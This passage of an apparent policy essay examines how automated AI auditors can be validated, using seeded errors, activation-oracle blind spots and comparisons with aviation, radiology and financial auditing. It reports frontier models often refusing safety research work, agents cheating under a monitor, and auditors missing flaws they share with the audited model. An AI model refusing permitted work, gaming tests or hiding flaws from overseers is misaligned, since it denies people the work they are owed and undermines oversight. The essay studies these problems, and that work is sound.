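Planting known faults, called seeded errors, can reveal that kind of silent failure. For research done by AI, Gan and Gan suggest planting a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test, or test questions that leaked into the training data. The testers mix these cases with verified clean ones, so they can count both the faults caught and the false alarms.

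People then review cases with the checker and without it, and the checker is also scored alone. Suppose the people score 2.71 in units of d′² and the checker scores 6.25. Together they should reach 8.96, the sum of the two scores, which means catching 91% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. If they catch only 80% at that rate, the combined score is about 6.2, no better than the checker alone. Either the people and the checker detect the same things, or the people defer to the checker even when they could have known better. A combined score above 8.96 would suggest that they complement each other.

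Retesting people after months with little practice shows how fast their skill fades, and repeating the checker's test on recent work shows whether the checker has become less reliable. These tests need to be fairly large. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′² is about 0.8 for people at this level. That is precise enough to distinguish a d′² of 2.71 from the 8.56 needed to catch 90% of errors, but not to detect the loss of 0.37 that one period without practice causes in the simulation. Adding 300 clean cases would make the estimate considerably more precise, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms.

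Planted errors can't show how well an auditor would do on the kinds of problem that nobody thought to plant. This is also the main weakness of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used.

### Who can validate an automated auditor

The people who validate an automated auditor need cases whose answers they know without asking it. They could train some models to have hidden flaws, leave others clean, and see which models the auditor reports as flawed. Outsiders did something similar when they gave a commercial AI the British breast screening test. But whoever chooses the flaws must know which ones would be dangerous in practice and have enough access to build realistic examples.

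An AI auditor that comes from the audited developer may have a blind spot. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal workings. The researchers built oracles on two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built on but caught the other model's. The same pattern appeared in twenty models with secret words.

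These quirks were artificial, and activation oracles are only one kind of automated auditor. Still, a developer that offers its own model as an auditor could honestly report excellent results on flaws planted in other companies' models, even if the auditor misses flaws it shares with the model it is auditing. Outsiders should therefore also test the auditor on flaws it might have inherited.

Chen and colleagues' experiment used one developer's model, Claude Opus 4.8, to run the agents, approve their code, and review the transcripts that the monitor had flagged for cheating. That is reasonable in a research project with published code and a benchmark hidden from the agents. In an independent audit, outsiders would also need to plant some cheating and see how much the monitor caught.

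Outsiders can already do some of this testing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, both since replaced by newer models, often refused to do safety work. Refusals are easy to notice, but an AI auditor that did poor work without saying so could be mistaken for a good one.

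The developer would also have practical control over an AI auditor that ran on its servers. It could update the model between the validation test and the audit, or read the auditors' questions. An outside firm could ask for a fixed version to run on machines the developer doesn't control, and keep its test cases secret. It could also use a competitor's model as a second auditor. The competitor might gain from a harsh report, so the firm would have to measure that model's false alarms as carefully as its misses.

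A developer's AI auditing tool can be useful in an independent audit, just as accountants use their clients' records. But the audit firm needs people who can investigate when that tool and a competitor's give different results, and who can check some of the cases where neither tool flags a problem.

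## What the cases share and where they differ

When two AI auditing tools disagree, the person who decides which is right must have learned that judgment somewhere. The table compares what happened to this kind of judgment in eight kinds of work. It lists flying and aircraft certification separately because their outcomes were so different. An asterisk marks thin evidence, such as a few interviews, a single workplace or an inference.

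| Work | Who exercised judgment afterwards | How newcomers learned | Cheap way to check the answer | Who outside could check | What protected the outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machining | Programmers at Lynn, operators at Kongsberg | On the job, as firms cut apprenticeships* | Yes, measure the part | Kongsberg's union, for management's computer systems* | A strong union with rights to information |
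| Radiology | Radiologists, and whoever sets the AI's cutoff* | By reading scans, though triage may remove many* | Yes, but biopsies and follow-up take time | The team behind the NHS readers' test; registries | Cases with known outcomes |
| Legal review | Senior lawyers who write instructions or label documents | Less and less by reading documents* | No, experts disagree about relevance | The opposing side and the judge | Negotiated access, and money for experts |
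| Software | Experienced engineers | In fewer junior jobs, with AI help | Partly, through tests and proofs | Almost nobody, if the code is private* | Public code and public records of flaws* |
| Airline flying | Pilots, who supervise automation | By hand first, at least until now | Yes, in a simulator | Government examiners and inspectors | Licenses and practice requirements |
| Aircraft certification | Largely the manufacturer's own unit | With fewer routine approvals to learn from* | No, some faults appear only in service | The FAA | Legal authority, weakened by missing information |
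| Financial auditing | Partners and managers, with some choices moving to central teams* | By testing records, now often offshore or in software | Rarely, many errors never come to light | Government-backed inspectors | Compulsory audits and a levy that pays for inspection |
| Frontier AI auditing | Developers' staff and a few hundred outsiders | Often at the developers* | Only for planted flaws and well-defined tests | METR, government institutes and a few others | Mostly the developers' consent |

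### Where judgment went

Braverman's argument fits legal review and aircraft certification best. In legal review, senior lawyers write the instructions, and contract reviewers or software apply them. In certification, much of the judgment moved to engineers employed by Boeing, the company being examined. The evidence from machining is mixed. Lynn and Kongsberg divided the work differently around the same machines, but across American metal industries, jobs shifted from the shop floor to graduates.

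Radiologists, pilots and experienced software engineers still make most of the judgments in their work. Studies have tested how well they would do without the software, but these were small or had no clean comparison, so the question remains open.

The evidence is weakest on newcomers. Software is the only case with good employment data, and the decline there has continued. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extend their payroll study to June 2026. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The gap was 16% in their previous update. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The study doesn't measure what young hires are learning.

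Eight cases also can't show how common each outcome is. Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, used a much larger sample, the 20.3 million people in American manufacturing in 1980. They compared industries by equipment per worker. Jobs in the more mechanized industries required more of some skills and less of others. When Adler and Borys weighted each skill by what employers paid for it, jobs in the more mechanized industries required slightly more skill overall.

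That counts against deskilling as a general rule, but the study compared industries in a single year and didn't follow any of them through a change. Weighting by pay also undercounts skills that employers undervalue, which may include catching a machine's mistakes.

### Autor and Thompson's theory

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation raises the skill a job requires when it takes over the easier tasks and lowers it when it takes over the hardest ones. In the first case, everyone left in the job must be able to do the hard tasks, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. In the second, more people qualify and pay falls. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, who used to need to know local streets well. After GPS arrived, there were many more drivers, and they earned less.

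To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions for 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018. They scored the expertise in each task by how rare the words describing it are in ordinary reading material, reasoning that a word like "conduit" appears in a description only when plainer words would take too long. When the expertise a job required rose by a tenth of a standard deviation per decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% per decade relative to other jobs and its employment fell by about 5%, with the number of tasks held constant.

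The measure is rough. It ranks dental assistants above computer scientists, and it underrates executives because their task descriptions are vague. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

Their best example is close to financial auditing. Between 1980 and 2018, software took over much of the routine work of bookkeepers, accounting clerks and auditing clerks. The number of these workers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks instead lost their more expert tasks. Their number nearly tripled, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

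Few of these clerks sign audit opinions, but the theory suggests that auditors could follow the same path if AI does the matching and tracing, leaving a smaller and better-paid profession. PwC's plan to hire fewer beginners would be consistent with this. The theory explains who qualifies for the remaining work but not how they became qualified. Auditors learned by doing the easier tasks, so automating those tasks could make experts both more valuable and harder to replace.

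Machining fits the theory less well. Employment of lathe, milling and turning machine operators collapsed. Autor and Thompson list these operators among four occupations that run counter to their model, and think automation and foreign trade almost surely explain the losses. The model assumes that every job keeps some simple tasks that no machine can do, which evidently wasn't true of these jobs.

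In the part of the study that comes closest to showing cause, Autor and Thompson predicted changes from the routine tasks each job contained in 1977. The expected effect on employment appeared only after they dropped the four exceptions, but the effect on pay appeared either way.

Lynn and Kongsberg show a different limit of the theory. Programming was the expert task on a computer-controlled machine, and one plant gave it to office staff while the other gave it to operators. The theory can predict what follows once a company has divided up the tasks, but it takes the division as given, and Braverman and his critics were arguing about the division itself.

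The theory has some early support in the case of AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, pay rose slightly more in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

### Doing the work and auditing the system

An auditor doesn't always need to do the work as well as the people under audit. The Transportation Department's inspector general didn't need to be an airline pilot to discover that the FAA didn't know how often pilots flew by hand. Cormack and Grossman showed that a published comparison of legal review tools was unfair by noticing that its two figures measured different tasks. Both findings came from knowing how to question evidence. But it took a radiologist to notice the missing chest drains.

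A small group of practitioners may be enough for auditing, even when most people in a trade have lost the skill. Kongsberg's union got useful scrutiny from one data shop steward and a colleague who monitored him. The concentration of skill that Braverman described harms auditing most when everyone who still has the skill works for the company under audit.

The group needs somewhere to learn, but that does not have to be the original job. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work.

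A small group can also become a bottleneck. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, in the first year of a rule that required more people to review. The number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 31.9%, so their average load grew from 11.6 papers to 14.1. A head count of AI auditors could likewise hide a shortage of people able to lead an audit.

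In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that people use "judgment" for both deciding what a system should achieve and checking whether it did. They expect the ability to check to fade without practice, but see no obvious reason why the ability to set goals would. A developer's managers could therefore keep setting goals long after their staff can no longer tell whether an agent has met them.

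### Why naming an overseer is not enough

Governments often respond to automation by putting a person in charge of it. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight required of them. The policies can do harm by making a flawed system look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. An official who approves everything still satisfies a rule that only requires a person to be involved.

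Experiments support Green's doubts. Margondai and colleagues cite one in which wrong AI suggestions cut radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. They also cite a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, which found that a person and an AI together did better than either alone when the person was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of those experiments used older and simpler systems, and their results varied widely. But as AI improves, more overseers will supervise systems that are better than they are at the task.

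An auditor has more time than such an overseer. But naming an auditor in a contract doesn't make the auditor competent, just as naming an official in a policy doesn't make the official competent. The White House Accord also doesn't define who is qualified.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the system. Margondai and colleagues would have the law set measurable standards, such as the share of errors that people and software together must catch, instead of requiring a person to be present. Both proposals are improvements, but somebody independent still has to judge the evidence.

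*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that courts can confirm that an agency produced its documents and followed its procedures, but not that the documents are accurate. The paper suggests that inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could provide outside audits if they had more technical staff.

### Conditions that kept outside checks working

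Access made the clearest difference. Outsiders learned most when the other side didn't choose what they saw. The NHS readers' test uses cases that the AI's developer didn't pick, and Cormack and Grossman had obtained the data behind the published comparison. LinkedIn's opponents and the FAA lacked that kind of access. But access doesn't help people who don't look carefully, as New York City's review of its bias audits showed.

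An easy way to check answers helps people tell who is competent. A radiologist who misses cancers will eventually have a poor record, but a financial auditor who misses fraud may look as good as any other for years. Clients and investors therefore have little besides reputation and price to judge auditors by.

Licenses and bargaining power protect practitioners directly and the people who check their work only indirectly. Licensing makes airlines pay for pilots' practice. Kongsberg's union won its members the right to program and a steward to examine management's systems. But a license offers little protection once the work becomes routine, as David Lola's lawsuit over document review showed.

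Legal demand gives auditors steady work, which is how American accountancy grew. It doesn't make the audits good, as New York City's experience shows.

Payment matters mainly because whoever pays an auditor can usually choose the auditor. Listed companies fund the inspectors of American audit firms through a levy, but no company can pick its inspector or drop one who is too strict. No single condition was enough alone. Arthur Andersen had licensed staff, legal demand for its audits and an expert who objected to Enron's accounting, but it was afraid to lose Enron as a client. The FAA had legal authority and didn't depend on Boeing's fees, but it lacked information.

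### How far AI auditing resembles the other cases

Aircraft certification is the closest match to AI auditing in staffing and information, because the maker has far more engineers than the examiner and knows which changes matter. But the FAA can keep an aircraft on the ground. An AI auditor in Illinois will report on a developer's compliance, but the developer won't need the auditor's approval to release a model.

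Financial auditing has the same problem with fees, but it has settled criteria, which AI auditing mostly lacks. In legal review, as in AI auditing, it is hard to estimate what a test has missed. But the opponent in a lawsuit has a strong reason to look for what was missed, and an AI audit has no such opponent unless someone appoints one.

AI auditing differs from radiology in the ground truth available. A biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer, but tests with planted flaws can't settle whether a particular model that behaved well under test is dangerous.

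Practice requirements work for pilots and reactor operators because their tasks change little from year to year, but AI changes too quickly for the analogy to hold. Margondai and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the length would more than triple between annual audits, and METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests that progress there is now faster. An auditor who practiced only on last year's models could meet a practice requirement and still be out of date.

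AI auditors have one advantage over everyone else in the table because they can copy the system, run the same test a thousand times, and plant a flaw in one copy to see whether their methods find it. Nobody can do that with a lawsuit or a company's accounts. These tests would partly make up for the missing ground truth, provided the developer gives auditors a copy of the system.
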